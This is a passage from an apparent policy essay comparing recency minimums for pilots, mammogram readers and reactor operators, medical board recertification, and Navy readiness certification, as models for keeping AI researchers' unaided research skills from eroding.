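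Advice can still help where people already want to practise. A pilot who likes flying by hand can point to the FAA's circular when a captain or manager objects, and an airline that wants to relax its policy has official support. Many pilots want to fly by hand, and some told IATA that it was the most enjoyable part of the job. Flying's *Union Urges 'Back-to-Basics' Approach to Pilot Skills* reports that the US pilots' union is also calling for more manual flying. AI researchers may be less willing to follow such advice if they are like the developers in METR's study.

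Airlines also have less to lose by following such advice than labs do. A hand-flown approach takes about as long as an automatic one. An airline that doesn't let its pilots practise perhaps saves a little fuel and gets a few smoother landings, but it doesn't gain a lead that grows over time, as a lab that skips practice might. If some airlines discourage practice even when they have so little to lose, labs in a close race would probably do less than airlines in response to advice alone.

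An airline can reasonably refuse to let pilots practise manual flying on ordinary flights, because passengers are aboard. But a researcher can usually run a small experiment badly without endangering anyone, so a lab that refused to allow practice would be doing so mainly to save research time.

Advani was wary of making manual flying compulsory, saying that "mandatory does not always lead to a better solution", and his respondents were divided. A quota could push a tired crew to hand-fly in poor weather at the end of the month to make up their hours. That danger is much smaller in a lab, so the main argument against a fixed minimum there is the lack of evidence about how much practice is enough.

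## Minimum amounts of recent work: pilots, mammogram readers and reactor operators

The FAA advises airlines against quotas for manual flying, but it has long enforced one for take-offs and landings. An airline pilot who has not made three of each in the past 90 days must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, who assesses other pilots, before returning to normal duty. US regulators have similar rules for doctors who read mammograms (breast X-rays) and for nuclear reactor operators.

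These rules require licence holders to have done a set amount of the work within a set period. Those who fall short keep their licence but lose the right to do the work on their own until they have done some of it under supervision.

The table compares the three rules as they stood in July 2026. In the eCFR, *Pilot qualification* contains the landing rule, *Quality standards* the mammogram rule, and *Conditions of licenses* the reactor rule. None of the rules specifies who pays, so the last row shows who usually does.

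| | Airline pilots | Mammogram readers | Reactor operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 14 CFR 121.439 | 21 CFR 900.12 | 10 CFR 55.53 |
| Minimum | 3 take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft | 960 examinations | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts |
| Period | Past 90 days | 24 months | Calendar quarter |
| After a lapse | No airline flying as a required pilot | No reading alone | No operator duties |
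| Way back | 3 take-offs and landings under a check pilot | 240 supervised examinations, or fewer if that brings the total to 960 | 40 hours of supervised shift work |
| Proof | Check pilot certifies a return | Clinic keeps records for inspectors | Plant certifies a return |
| Usual source of money | Passenger flights | Patients' examinations | Electricity sales |

### Staying current and coming back

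Airline pilots may make their three required landings in an approved simulator. A qualified person must occupy each crew seat, and the instructor may not instantly move the simulated aircraft to a new position, so the crew must fly back around between landings. FLYING's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls these sessions a routine chore for international relief pilots, who take over on long flights while colleagues rest. Airlines also sent many domestic pilots to the simulator during the pandemic.

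A pilot who hasn't made enough recent take-offs and landings must pass a test that includes a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing from an instrument approach to the lowest limits the FAA permits the pilot's airline. The check pilot can add other manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient. The landing rule doesn't require this test of pilots who stay current, although other rules require them to train in a simulator.

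New mammogram readers must interpret at least 240 examinations under supervision in the six months before they qualify. The minimum of 960, which works out at 40 a month, takes effect about two years later. A reader who falls short must make up the difference under supervision, up to a maximum of 240 examinations. Someone with 900 would need 60 more, and someone with 500 would need 240 instead of 460. Under the definition in the 1999 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the supervisor reviews, discusses and confirms each diagnosis and signs the report before it enters the patient's records, so every supervised examination takes up two doctors' time.

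Clinics must keep records of their mammogram readers' experience, and keep them for two years after a reader leaves. A 1997 notice on GovInfo, the US government's document site, describes yearly inspections by federal or state inspectors, with federal inspectors rechecking a sample of the clinics that states inspect. The landing rule for pilots and the shift rule for reactor operators themselves require a signature only when someone returns after a lapse.

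Power-reactor operators must work at least 56 or 60 hours a quarter, while operators of non-power reactors, such as a university research reactor, need only four. Power-plant operators who fall below the minimum must work 40 hours under direction in the job they will return to, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. Operators must also complete a requalification programme and have a medical examination every two years. In *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, mentions using its examiners for requalification inspections, so it does not rely on hours worked alone.

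### Where the numbers come from

None of the three regulations includes a reason for the minimum it sets. The landing rule's published history goes back to 1978 and the shift rule's to 1987. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started with interim rules for mammography in 1993. *Quality Standards and Certification Requirements for Mammography Facilities; Personnel Requirements* (1996) proposed changes to the requirements for readers and other staff, and the current standards replaced the interim ones in April 1999.

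The FAA wants scientific evidence before airlines set quotas for manual flying, but it states no evidence for its own landing quota. That quota may be easier to defend because pilots rarely have to do anything extra to meet it. A pilot on short routes can make the required three landings in an ordinary week.

A study would have to show that people get noticeably worse below a particular minimum to support it. Comparing busy people with less busy ones is not enough, because hospitals may send more work to their better readers, and people who are good at a job may choose to do more of it. Following the same people as their workload changed would give better evidence. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that short-haul pilots flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. This fits the idea that recent landings matter, but the two groups differ in other ways, and the result can't show whether three landings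 in 90 days are enough.

A rough minimum can still be useful. If a doctor has read only 20 mammograms in two years, a clinic can decide without a study that a colleague should check the next few. The exact number matters more for people close to the minimum. People who are out of practice will pass if it is too low, while setting it too high could push out part-time readers and leave some clinics with nobody to read their images.

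### What a count leaves out

A count shows that someone did the work, but not how hard it was or how well they did it. If five examinations in every 1,000 showed a cancer, for example, a reader who did 960 in two years would see about five cancers. The other examinations would be useful practice at recognising healthy breasts, but not at spotting cancer. Similarly, a reactor operator could stay current by working seven quiet shifts a quarter on a plant running at steady power, without starting up the reactor or dealing with a fault.

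The landing rule does not require pilots to fly the whole approach by hand, so the autopilot can fly most of it. RASG-PA cites an average of under five minutes of manual flying per flight. At that rate, a pilot who made only three flights in 90 days would fly by hand for less than 15 minutes. The FAA uses stricter wording for smaller operators, such as charter companies. The eCFR's *Pilot qualifications* requires their captains to have made the landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls" before they carry passengers, but it does not limit how long the autopilot can fly before the landing.

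Pilots who meet the landing requirement can still lose other skills, because it does not cover the mental work that computers have taken over. Casner and colleagues tested working airline pilots who had presumably made their three landings, and nearly all of them made mistakes when they had to navigate without the flight computer or deal with a faulty speed reading.

Fixed periods also allow long gaps. An operator could work five 12-hour shifts in the first days of January and five more in the last days of June, and stay current after more than five months away from the controls. A pilot could make all three landings on one day, and a mammogram reader could do all 960 examinations in the first year and none in the second. The clinic can also choose to end the 24 months on the date of its yearly inspection, the last day of the previous quarter, or any date in between.

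The mammography rules do limit how often the same work counts towards some of their other requirements. Medical physicists, who check the equipment, must survey at least six machines in 24 months, and can't count the same machine twice within 60 days. Doctors who teach a course can count it only once towards their required education, however often they repeat it. A lab that sets a minimum for unaided research might need a similar restriction, because researchers could otherwise meet the minimum by repeating an easy experiment.

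### Whether work done with AI should count

The mammogram rule counts examinations that a doctor has "interpreted or multi-read" and does not distinguish those in which an AI marked suspicious areas first. It therefore seems to allow a doctor to meet the whole minimum with an AI's help.

The Polish colonoscopy study shows how a count of this kind could mislead. After the AI arrived, the total number of examinations rose by 74%, while the number done without AI fell by 18%. A count of all examinations would have suggested that the doctors were getting far more practice, even as their detection rate without AI fell. Even if the heavier workload caused that fall, the count rose as performance got worse.

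Some work done with AI could reasonably count towards the minimum. Examinations already count when two or more doctors interpret them, which is called multi-reading. A doctor who studies the images, reaches a conclusion and then compares it with the AI's is still practising, and may learn something from the comparison.

How much practice a doctor gets from reading with AI probably depends largely on whether the doctor sees the AI's answer first. The inexperienced readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so many of them were evidently following it. The minimum could count only examinations in which the doctor recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's. This would add little time, whereas counting only fully unaided readings might slow down a clinic that relied on AI to get through its list.

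A minimum count would have a different problem if AI handled the obviously normal examinations and left the doubtful ones to doctors. Doctors would then read fewer but harder images, and some could fall below the minimum of 960 while getting better practice than before.

### When the counted work does not pay for itself

In all three fields, the work that counts toward the minimum is work the employer needs done anyway. Airlines have to land their aircraft, and power plants need operators in the control room around the clock. Most people exceed the minimum just by doing their jobs, so it affects only those who have been away or do little of the work. A researcher who hands every experiment to an AI does no unaided research on the job. If only unaided research counted, the lab would have to set aside time for the entire minimum.

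The reactor rule's 56 to 60 hours a quarter is about 11% of working time over thirteen 40-hour weeks, or slightly more than half a day a week. If researchers had to do that much unaided work and it produced nothing, the earlier formula with *a* = 0.3 gives a loss of 12 or 13 days of progress a year. The mammogram minimum is much lighter. At an assumed five minutes each, 960 examinations take 80 hours over two years, about 2% of full-time work, and the same formula gives a loss of about two days a year.

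Relief pilots are more like AI researchers, because their ordinary work may not include enough landings. An airline has good reason to give them simulator sessions, even though these carry no passengers, because it can't use the pilots otherwise. Its US competitors have to follow the same rule, so none of them can get ahead by skipping the sessions. A binding minimum would likewise remove the option of skipping practice for the labs it covered. In the payoff table, that option led both labs to a worse result. But three landings take far less time than designing and running an experiment, so labs would have more to gain by evading the rule than airlines do.

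The penalty also depends on a licence. It gives the airline, clinic or plant its own reason to keep people current, because the employer loses the use of anyone who lapses and has to find a qualified colleague to supervise their return. AI researchers have no licence, so a lab or regulator would first have to reserve some task for people with enough recent practice.

That supervision is only possible if enough people are still in practice. During the pandemic, many pilots needed simulator landings at around the same time, but airlines still had check pilots to supervise them. If AI takes over the same tasks from everyone in a lab, the people who should supervise a colleague's return may be out of practice too.

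Regulators can also loosen a minimum later. In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules under an executive order to modernise them. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists more flexibility in licensing control-room staff among the changes, but does not mention the shift minimum. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the overhaul would maintain strong safety margins while "eliminating unnecessary constraints".

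The proposal appears to be the revision of the operator licensing rules that the NRC had expected to publish in April. By May, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the proposal for July and the final rule for 31 March 2027, a date that could also slip. AI developers would have a stronger financial reason than power plants to call minimum hours an unnecessary constraint, because those hours would slow their research, whereas an operator's shifts help keep the plant running.

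## Periodic re-examination: recertification of doctors

Private medical boards in the United States test specialists' knowledge directly throughout their careers, instead of counting how much work the specialists have done. Doctors call this recertification, or maintenance of certification.

American doctors need a state licence to practise, but the law does not require certification by a specialty board. In 2026, the boards' umbrella organisation, the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), had 24 member boards covering 38 specialties and 90 subspecialties. The pressure to be certified comes from hospitals and insurers. Psychiatrists who sued the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology (ABPN) alleged that almost all medical organisations require certification for employment, for the right to treat patients in a hospital and for coverage by health insurance plans, according to Zelle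 LLP's *The Seventh Circuit Affirms the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology's Win*.

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies internists (doctors who treat adults, mostly without surgery) and subspecialists such as cardiologists. Until 1990, it issued certificates for life. Doctors who already had those certificates kept them, but anyone certified later had to pass another exam every ten years to stay certified. Robert Roswell, chair-elect of ABIM's board of directors, told Fierce Healthcare that medicine was changing quickly even then.

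In 2022, ABIM added an alternative to the ten-year exam, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, in which doctors receive 30 questions a quarter for five years. According to MDedge, they can answer on a phone and get immediate feedback with references for further reading. ABIM reports that 85% of the doctors due for assessment in 2026 chose the quarterly questions. Doctors must also earn points for other learning activities.

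ABIM's *Meeting the Assessment Requirement* reports that 99% of the 94,672 certificates due in 2025 met the requirement. Nine in ten certificates met it through quarterly questions, which doctors must take part in every year but which lead to a pass or fail decision only after five years, so the 99% is not a pass rate. Most specialties introduced the questions in 2022, so by the end of 2025 none of these doctors had yet lost certification because of low scores. Among doctors who took the ten-year exam in the year it was due, 94% passed. Those who fail have another year to pass before they lose certification.

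Britain's equivalent, revalidation, is a legal requirement and has no exam. Since December 2012, the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, has required every licensed doctor to revalidate, normally every five years. Doctors have an appraisal each year at which they discuss evidence about their whole practice, including training, reviews of their own work, serious incidents and complaints. At least once every five years, they also collect feedback from patients and colleagues. The GMC decides whether to renew the licence after a senior doctor, usually at the same employer, recommends renewing it or postponing the decision, or reports that the doctor has not taken part.

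An appraisal can cover things an exam misses, such as how a doctor treats patients and responds to mistakes. But it is mostly based on results from ordinary work. If a lab appraised its researchers this way, it would judge what they produced with AI, and someone who had lost their fallback skill could still do well. The senior doctor's role would also be awkward in a lab, because the person making the recommendation would work for the company that loses research time if a colleague has to stop and retrain.

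### What recertification costs

Most of the cost of recertification is doctors' time. *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* (Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi, 2015) estimated that ABIM's 2015 rules would cost $5.7 billion over ten years. Fees to the board made up $561 million of this, and the rest was the value of 32.7 million hours of doctors' time. The cost per doctor would average $23,607, or about $2,400 a year. ABIM had suggested $200 to $400 a year, which left out doctors' time.

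Nobody had measured how long doctors spent on recertification, so Sandhu and colleagues assumed 14 hours in an ordinary year, based mostly on ABIM's estimates, and 42 hours in a year with an exam. Their 95% confidence interval for the total cost runs from $3.0 billion to $8.3 billion.

For each doctor, this comes to about 15 hours a year, or less than 1% of full-time work. If researchers spent as long on an exam, they would lose less than one day of progress a year, according to the earlier formula with *a* = 0.3. Many would also need to practise to pass, which could take much longer. But each could decide how much to practise. Someone who kept their skills easily might need very little practice, whereas a fixed minimum takes the same time from everyone.

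### Whether it improves care

When ABIM stopped issuing lifetime certificates, it created two groups that researchers could compare. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared 956 general internists first certified in 1991, who had to recertify in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. It followed their patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, before and after the 2001 deadline. The main outcome was hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented.

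| | Had to recertify | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, 1999–2000 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| The same, 2002–2005 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Yearly cost of care per patient, 1999–2000 | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| The same, 2002–2005 | $7,633 | $7,793 |

Admissions rose by almost the same amount in both groups. After adjustment, the difference was 0.1 per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.9, which makes a large effect unlikely. Costs rose by $167 less per patient in the group that had to recertify.

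The date on the certificate determined who had to recertify, so the study is better evidence about cause than a comparison of volunteers with everyone else. Still, the two groups might have developed differently for other reasons, and the study can't separate the effect of the exam from that of the rest of the programme. Lower costs may also mean less care rather than better care. The researchers, interviewed for *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), said that their results neither supported nor ruled out an effect on quality.

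The doctors who had to recertify saw about 88 of these patients each, so if recertification did cause the saving of $167 per patient, it saved about $14,700 per doctor a year. Sandhu and colleagues calculate that the 2015 programme would pay for itself if it saved $2,692 per doctor a year. They warn against applying the $167 figure to that programme, though, because its content and the doctors it covered were different.

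A smaller study in the same issue of the journal JAMA found no sign of a benefit. *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) compared 71 internists whose certificates expired with 34 whose certificates did not, all at four medical centres for military veterans. The two groups did equally well on ten measures of routine care, such as controlling blood pressure and prescribing aspirin after a heart attack. But with so few doctors, some estimates were very imprecise. For aspirin, the data were consistent with anything from 42% lower odds of a prescription to 68% higher odds. The study also looked at a single year, so it couldn't compare how each group had changed.

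Doctors who choose to stay certified seem to give somewhat better routine care. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* compared 1,260 internists 20 years after they were first certified, and those who had kept their certification did better on measures such as regular tests for patients with diabetes. This may be only because conscientious doctors are more likely both to recertify and to order the right tests.

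*Greater Physician Knowledge Linked to Lower Use of Low-Value Services* (HealthDay, 2026) describes a study by Vandergrift, a researcher at ABIM, and colleagues, who linked the quarterly exam scores of 7,089 general internists to the care of 898,365 Medicare patients. They tracked the use of 25 services that bring patients little or no benefit. In a year, 28.6% of patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter received at least one of these services, compared with 31.0% of patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. According to ABIM, most of the difference came from two tests, one for a thyroid hormone and one for prostate cancer in men aged 75 or over.

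Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, found that new doctors' scores on the first certification exam predicted what happened to their hospital patients, but ratings from the doctors' training programmes did not. This counts against relying on appraisal alone, at least for doctors at the start of their careers.

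A study of 1,301 doctors, *Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care* (2019), found that well-organised practices gave better care only where the doctor had scored well on the recertification exam. Caosun and Aral's model of AI use has a similar case, in which a tool is worth more to a skilled worker.

All these score studies suggest that the exams measure something that matters to patients, but they do not show that requiring the exams improves care. The doctors who score well may be ones who would treat patients just as well without an exam, and in that case abolishing it would not change their care. Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, reached a similar view of licensing exams. They found that scores correlated with later performance, but found no proof that the exams improved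 it. The GMC's *A review on the impact of licensing examinations for doctors* adds that 50 of the papers reviewed consisted of reasoned argument or opinion.

A more recent review of 44 studies, covering more than a million doctors, linked better exam results to lower patient mortality, fewer complaints and better prescribing. ABIM, which publicised the review in August 2026, describes it as independent. However, the reviewers came from the University of Ottawa and the Medical Council of Canada, which runs Canada's national licensing exam and so has an interest in the result. The review also examined exam scores, not the effect of repeating the exam.

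### The revolt against ABIM

By 2014, 73% of doctors enrolled in ABIM's ten-year maintenance of certification (MOC) programme had waited until the ninth year before doing any of the required activities. ABIM therefore began requiring some activity every two years and 100 points every five. Doctors also had to complete modules on patient safety, patients' views and the quality of their own practice. ABIM planned to list doctors with lifetime certificates as "not meeting MOC requirements" if they did not take part.

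In *Board Certification*, Gilman, Miller and Goldstein (2017) call the response an "open revolt". More than 19,000 people signed an online petition. In January 2015, Paul Teirstein, a cardiologist at the Scripps Clinic in California, launched a rival board, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (Healio, 2015). The new board renews doctors' certification on evidence of continuing education, without another exam.

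ABIM gave way the next month. "ABIM clearly got it wrong," its president, Richard Baron, wrote to doctors in *ABIM Announces Immediate Changes to MOC Program* (2015), admitting that the board had launched programmes that "weren't ready". The board suspended the modules on practice, patients' views and safety for at least two years and froze its fees. It kept the exam but promised to make it closer to what doctors did at work.

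Teirstein also cites research in his case against the established boards, saying that the study by Hayes and colleagues "completely and simply supports our position" that recertification has no effect on care. That claim is too strong for a study of 105 doctors at four centres, but the study does put the burden on the boards to show a benefit.

Some states have limited how much hospitals and insurers can rely on recertification. In 2017, the Texas Legislature barred hospitals from treating doctors differently based on recertification unless a hospital's legal status or accreditation depended on it. Texas also makes an exception if a hospital's medical staff votes to use recertification, according to the Maryland Health Care Commission's comparison of state laws. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* bars insurers from penalising doctors who do not take part, but that section expires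 in April 2029. A similar New York bill was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07913* (2025).

The lawsuits have done less to change recertification. Internists argued that ABIM used its control of certification to force them to buy renewals, and lost on appeal in February 2021, Competition Policy International's *Medical Board Wins Appeal of Antitrust Suit* reports. The psychiatrists who sued the ABPN argued that its programme competed unfairly with other continuing education. They lost their appeal in October 2025, when the judges did not accept that doctors would see the two as substitutes. One judge dissented, accusing her colleagues of raising the standard for such claims partway through the case. In January 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, Law360 reports.

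A newer case against ABIM has got further, though it concerns initial certification, not recertification. Associations of osteopathic doctors, who train in a separate branch of American medicine, object to ABIM's rules on who may vouch that a candidate is ready for certification. In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) urged the judge to reject ABIM's argument that professional bodies can set such standards without liability for monopolisation. In July, the judge let the monopoly claim proceed and dismissed the others, according to *ABIM Lawsuit* (2026) from the American College of Osteopathic Internists, one of the plaintiffs. The judge has not yet decided whether ABIM broke the law.

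The boards and their supporters say doctors have a duty to show they are still competent. Robert Wachter, a former chair of ABIM, argued in KevinMD's *Dr. Robert Wachter in defense of the ABIM* (2015) that the public and the government give doctors extraordinary autonomy, and that doctors owe them proof in return. He accepted that the board had made mistakes, but said they came from "trying to do good but challenging work for the right reason". Patients may reasonably want to know which doctors have kept up, so the argument does not depend on showing that exams improve care. It applies at least as well to AI labs, which largely judge the safety of their own models.

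ABIM's *Survey finds many physicians report learning and changing patient care* (2025) also found that 95% of respondents said they learned from the quarterly questions, and 73% said they had changed how they treated patients or intended to. These are doctors' own reports, and it is easy to say you intend to change without doing so. But doctors dislike the new format less than the programme that provoked the revolt, and more than 92,000 now use it.

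### An exam for AI researchers

An exam has an advantage over advice and a minimum number of hours because it measures fallback skill directly. Researchers could practise however they liked, and a lab could not meet the requirement by logging hours of easy work. Nobody would need to know in advance how much practice is enough.

But exams tend, over time, to test what examiners can mark easily. When ABIM scaled back its recertification requirements in 2015, it suspended the parts that dealt with doctors' own practice and kept the test of knowledge. Ease of marking was not the only reason, since the suspended parts had other faults. But questions with a single right answer are quicker to write and mark, and easier to defend if someone who fails complains. In AI research, the equivalent would be coding problems that a computer can check. Researchers might pass those easily and still be unable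 to tell whether an experiment answers the question it was meant to answer.

Doctors also turned against ABIM's programme because they saw little connection with their work, and the boards have since tried to make their assessments more relevant. ABIM now offers versions of the quarterly questions for doctors who treat a narrow range of conditions. In 2026, the board for physical medicine and rehabilitation, ABPMR, began including a question about relevance in its assessments. A lab could copy this approach only in part, because researchers' daily work now consists largely of directing AI, and an exam that followed it closely would stop testing what they can do without AI.

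An exam on unaided research will therefore always seem somewhat remote from the job. Researchers might accept it more readily if the problems came from real cases, such as a false result that a lab had believed for weeks, because they would at least see why the skill mattered. Even then, a lab that thought the exam pointless could lobby against it, as doctors did in Texas, and a few rich companies may find that easier than thousands of doctors did.

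Doctors who put off preparing until the ninth year of a ten-year cycle may have been ready for the exam but less prepared between exams. Five or ten years is also far too long an interval for AI research, where methods change within months and a researcher could lose a skill soon after passing. A short test every few months would catch the loss earlier. Unannounced tests would give researchers a reason to stay in practice all year, though they would interrupt more work.

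Researchers would have to take such a test in a supervised room, on computers without access to a model, much like doctors' old ten-year exam. Doctors now take their test on their own phones, but if researchers did the same, AI could answer many of the questions. Some researchers would probably use it despite the rules, as some participants did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies.

Finding examiners would be harder in AI research than in medicine. Medical boards recruit them from the profession, and more than 300 volunteer doctors sit on the ABPN's exam committees, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. There are enough specialists at enough hospitals that no single employer controls the exam. But a few labs employ most of the people who could write a hard problem in frontier AI research or mark the answers. If those labs ran the exam together, they could make it so easy that none of their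 staff failed. They could also make it favour their own methods, so that researchers from smaller companies did badly.

The second possibility could put the labs in conflict with antitrust law. In its statement on the ABIM case, the U.S. Department of Justice quotes a Supreme Court warning that professional standards set by active competitors "may blend with private anticompetitive motives". The department notes that some legal protections for standards bodies depend on openness, a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal. An exam board of only lab employees would struggle to show a balance of interests.

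An outside body could run the exam instead. METR has already timed skilled people on research tasks to calibrate its time horizons, and the NRC uses its own examiners for reactor operators. But a government body would have to compete with lab salaries to hire examiners. Former lab researchers could do the job for a while, although some would still own shares in their old employer or hope to go back, and their knowledge would soon be out of date.

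The outside body would need fewer experts if it set problems whose answers it already knew, because examiners could then mark the answers without being better researchers than the candidates. For example, a lab could supply the records of an experiment that its staff misread until they found a bug. Candidates would get the same records and have a day to work out what was wrong without AI. Labs could write problems for each other's staff, and the outside body could choose which to use and mark the answers without seeing candidates' names.

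The problems would have to be new each time, since people who train on familiar failures may do no better on unfamiliar ones, as with the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study. Labs may be reluctant to provide these problems. A rival could learn from a record of a failed experiment what the lab was trying to do, and a lab that has just spent weeks finding a mistake has little reason to spare its competitors the same work.

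## Readiness standards and reports: the military

Armed forces have to keep people ready for work they hope never to do. A warship's ordinary duties give its crew little practice at fighting, so commanders schedule training, governments pay for it, and officers report whether each unit is ready.

In the United States, Congress funds military practice directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Defense Department's budget for fiscal year 2027 includes $190 billion for "core readiness". Only part of this pays for practice, such as flying hours and training for large-scale combat, because it also covers equipment upkeep. A squadron loses no sales by flying a training mission, nor does a nuclear weapons laboratory by running a design exercise, but an AI lab has to take practice time out of its own research.

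### From a task to a rating

US Navy crews have to demonstrate their skills in several areas, including navigation, for their ship to be certified. The Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) describes four stages in this process. Trainers check that the equipment works, go over the basics, and give the crew hands-on practice. The Afloat Training Group, an organisation outside the ship, then assesses the crew as it performs the set tasks. One of the tasks for navigation is a precision anchorage, in which the crew has to drop anchor at a planned spot.

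Certifications expire, and ships based in the United States have to earn all of theirs again in each 36-month cycle. Ships based in Japan follow a 24-month cycle.

The ship's commander then reports what the crew can do. An older version of the Congressional Research Service primer lists the ratings for each task as Y (yes), Q (qualified yes) or N (no). Every month, the commander also gives the whole unit a "C-rating", which depends on its people, supplies, equipment and training. A crew that has not passed its anchorage exercise may therefore get a Q or an N for navigation, and the gap in training can lower the ship's C-rating.

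These ratings go into a central reporting system. Section 117 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, requires the system to measure readiness in an "objective, accurate, and timely manner". Units must report a change in their overall status within 24 hours. Under section 482 of the same title, the Secretary of Defense sends Congress a written report twice a year and briefs it in the other two quarters. The report must describe each readiness problem, its causes, and the department's short-term plan for addressing it, including the schedule and cost.

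Commanders who sign their units' ratings have a reason to be generous, since a poor rating reflects on them too. In 2019, Congress ordered the military to stop commanders from raising their own unit's C-rating on subjective grounds. PolicyRisk's *§482 Readiness Reports* (2026), a copy of the law with its notes, shows that a general or admiral higher in the chain of command can waive the ban, but Congress must be notified of each waiver.

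Until 2024, Congress required the reports to summarise each upgrade or downgrade a commander made to a rating and give the commander's reasons. It now requires only the totals for each service. Readers can tell from these whether upgrades are becoming common, but not whether they are justified. Some may be, because a commander can know that a crew is good at a task it has not formally passed. A research manager could likewise vouch for the skill of a colleague who had missed a test.

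### Ships with no time to train

The Navy's cruisers and destroyers based in Japan were much like a lab under competitive pressure, because someone wanted the ships for something else during every week of training. In *Navy Readiness*, Pendleton (2017) presented to the Senate the findings of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO compared the planned schedules of ships based in Japan with those of ships based in the United States.

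| Share of planned schedule | Based in the US | Based in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 26% | 0% |
| Maintenance | 18% | 33% |
| Deployment | 19% | 67% |
| Sustainment (trained and available if needed) | 36% | 0% |

If a lab set aside 26% of its researchers' time for practice, it would lose about 32 days of progress a year, according to the earlier formula with *a* = 0.3. The Navy can set aside so much time for training at home because it has other ships to send. In Japan, the Navy treated ships as available whenever they were not in major maintenance. Crews there trained at sea or between voyages, which Navy staff called "train on the margins".

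The gaps then shrank. The average cruiser or destroyer in the Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific, spent 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016. Several commands requested ships, and the U.S. Navy review team found that nobody ranked the requests properly, so "every task was a priority". The fleet held no scheduling conferences after November 2016. Repairs also overran, which left even less time for training.

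By June 2017, 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired, up from 7% in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been expired for at least five months. The 37% is a share of certifications, although The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) gave it as a share of ships. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare, and the Navy's reviewers found almost every ship based in Japan had at least one expired certification.

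Ships with expired certifications could still sail if they had a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan, which worked as a waiver. In the plan, the captain explained why the crew could not renew the certification, what might go wrong, how to reduce the danger in the meantime, and when the crew would renew it. Headquarters was supposed to judge whether the ship should sail.

Nearly all the plans for ships based in Yokosuka, the Navy's main base in Japan, listed lack of training time as the cause and rescheduled training as the remedy. Rescheduling did not make a ship safer in the meantime. The reviewers concluded that the plans had become an administrative acknowledgement of lapses and made ships look available when they were not fully certified. The Seventh Fleet's commander, whose fleet needed those ships for its missions, had authority over the decision to use them.

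The missions had been going well, which convinced headquarters that its earlier decisions were sound. A lab could make the same mistake if it judged its cuts to practice by its research output.

The GAO had reported in May 2015 that these ships had no dedicated training periods, and recommended a schedule they could sustain. The Defense Department agreed and said later that year that it had drawn one up. In August 2017, Pacific Fleet officials told the GAO that the new schedule for cruisers and destroyers was still under review. Congress and the department had been told about the problem, but no rule required untrained ships to stay in port.

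### What investigators blamed for the collisions

On 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven of its sailors died. On 21 August, the destroyer USS John S. McCain, also based at Yokosuka, collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten of its sailors died. Two other Navy ships had less serious accidents in the western Pacific that year.

In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause of the first collision was that the destroyer's bridge team failed to take early and substantial action to keep clear. The Navy's poor oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue contributed, as did the container ship's watch officer.

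The officer in charge of the Fitzgerald's bridge saw two ships on radar when they were 12 miles away, about 22 minutes before the collision. She did not call the captain, although his orders required it. She had slept for only an hour since four the previous morning. The ship's second-in-command told the NTSB that he did not trust her in the role, but he had not told the captain.

Training has a larger part in the findings on the McCain. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. A crew member trying to move control of the engines to a second console moved the steering there as well. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, although it worked throughout. In the confusion,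 the ship turned across the tanker's path.

Three of the sailors on the McCain's bridge were on loan from a ship under repair. The McCain's records listed all three as qualified, but two had received their qualifications the day they came aboard, without doing anything to requalify on the new ship.

It is harder to say how much the lapsed certifications mattered. CNN reported GAO data showing that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain lacked six of ten. The Navy objected to the findings. Navy reviewers found that all four ships in that year's accidents held navigation certifications, but that their surface warfare certifications had lapsed nine to 17 months earlier. Both accounts can be right if the GAO's ten did not include navigation.

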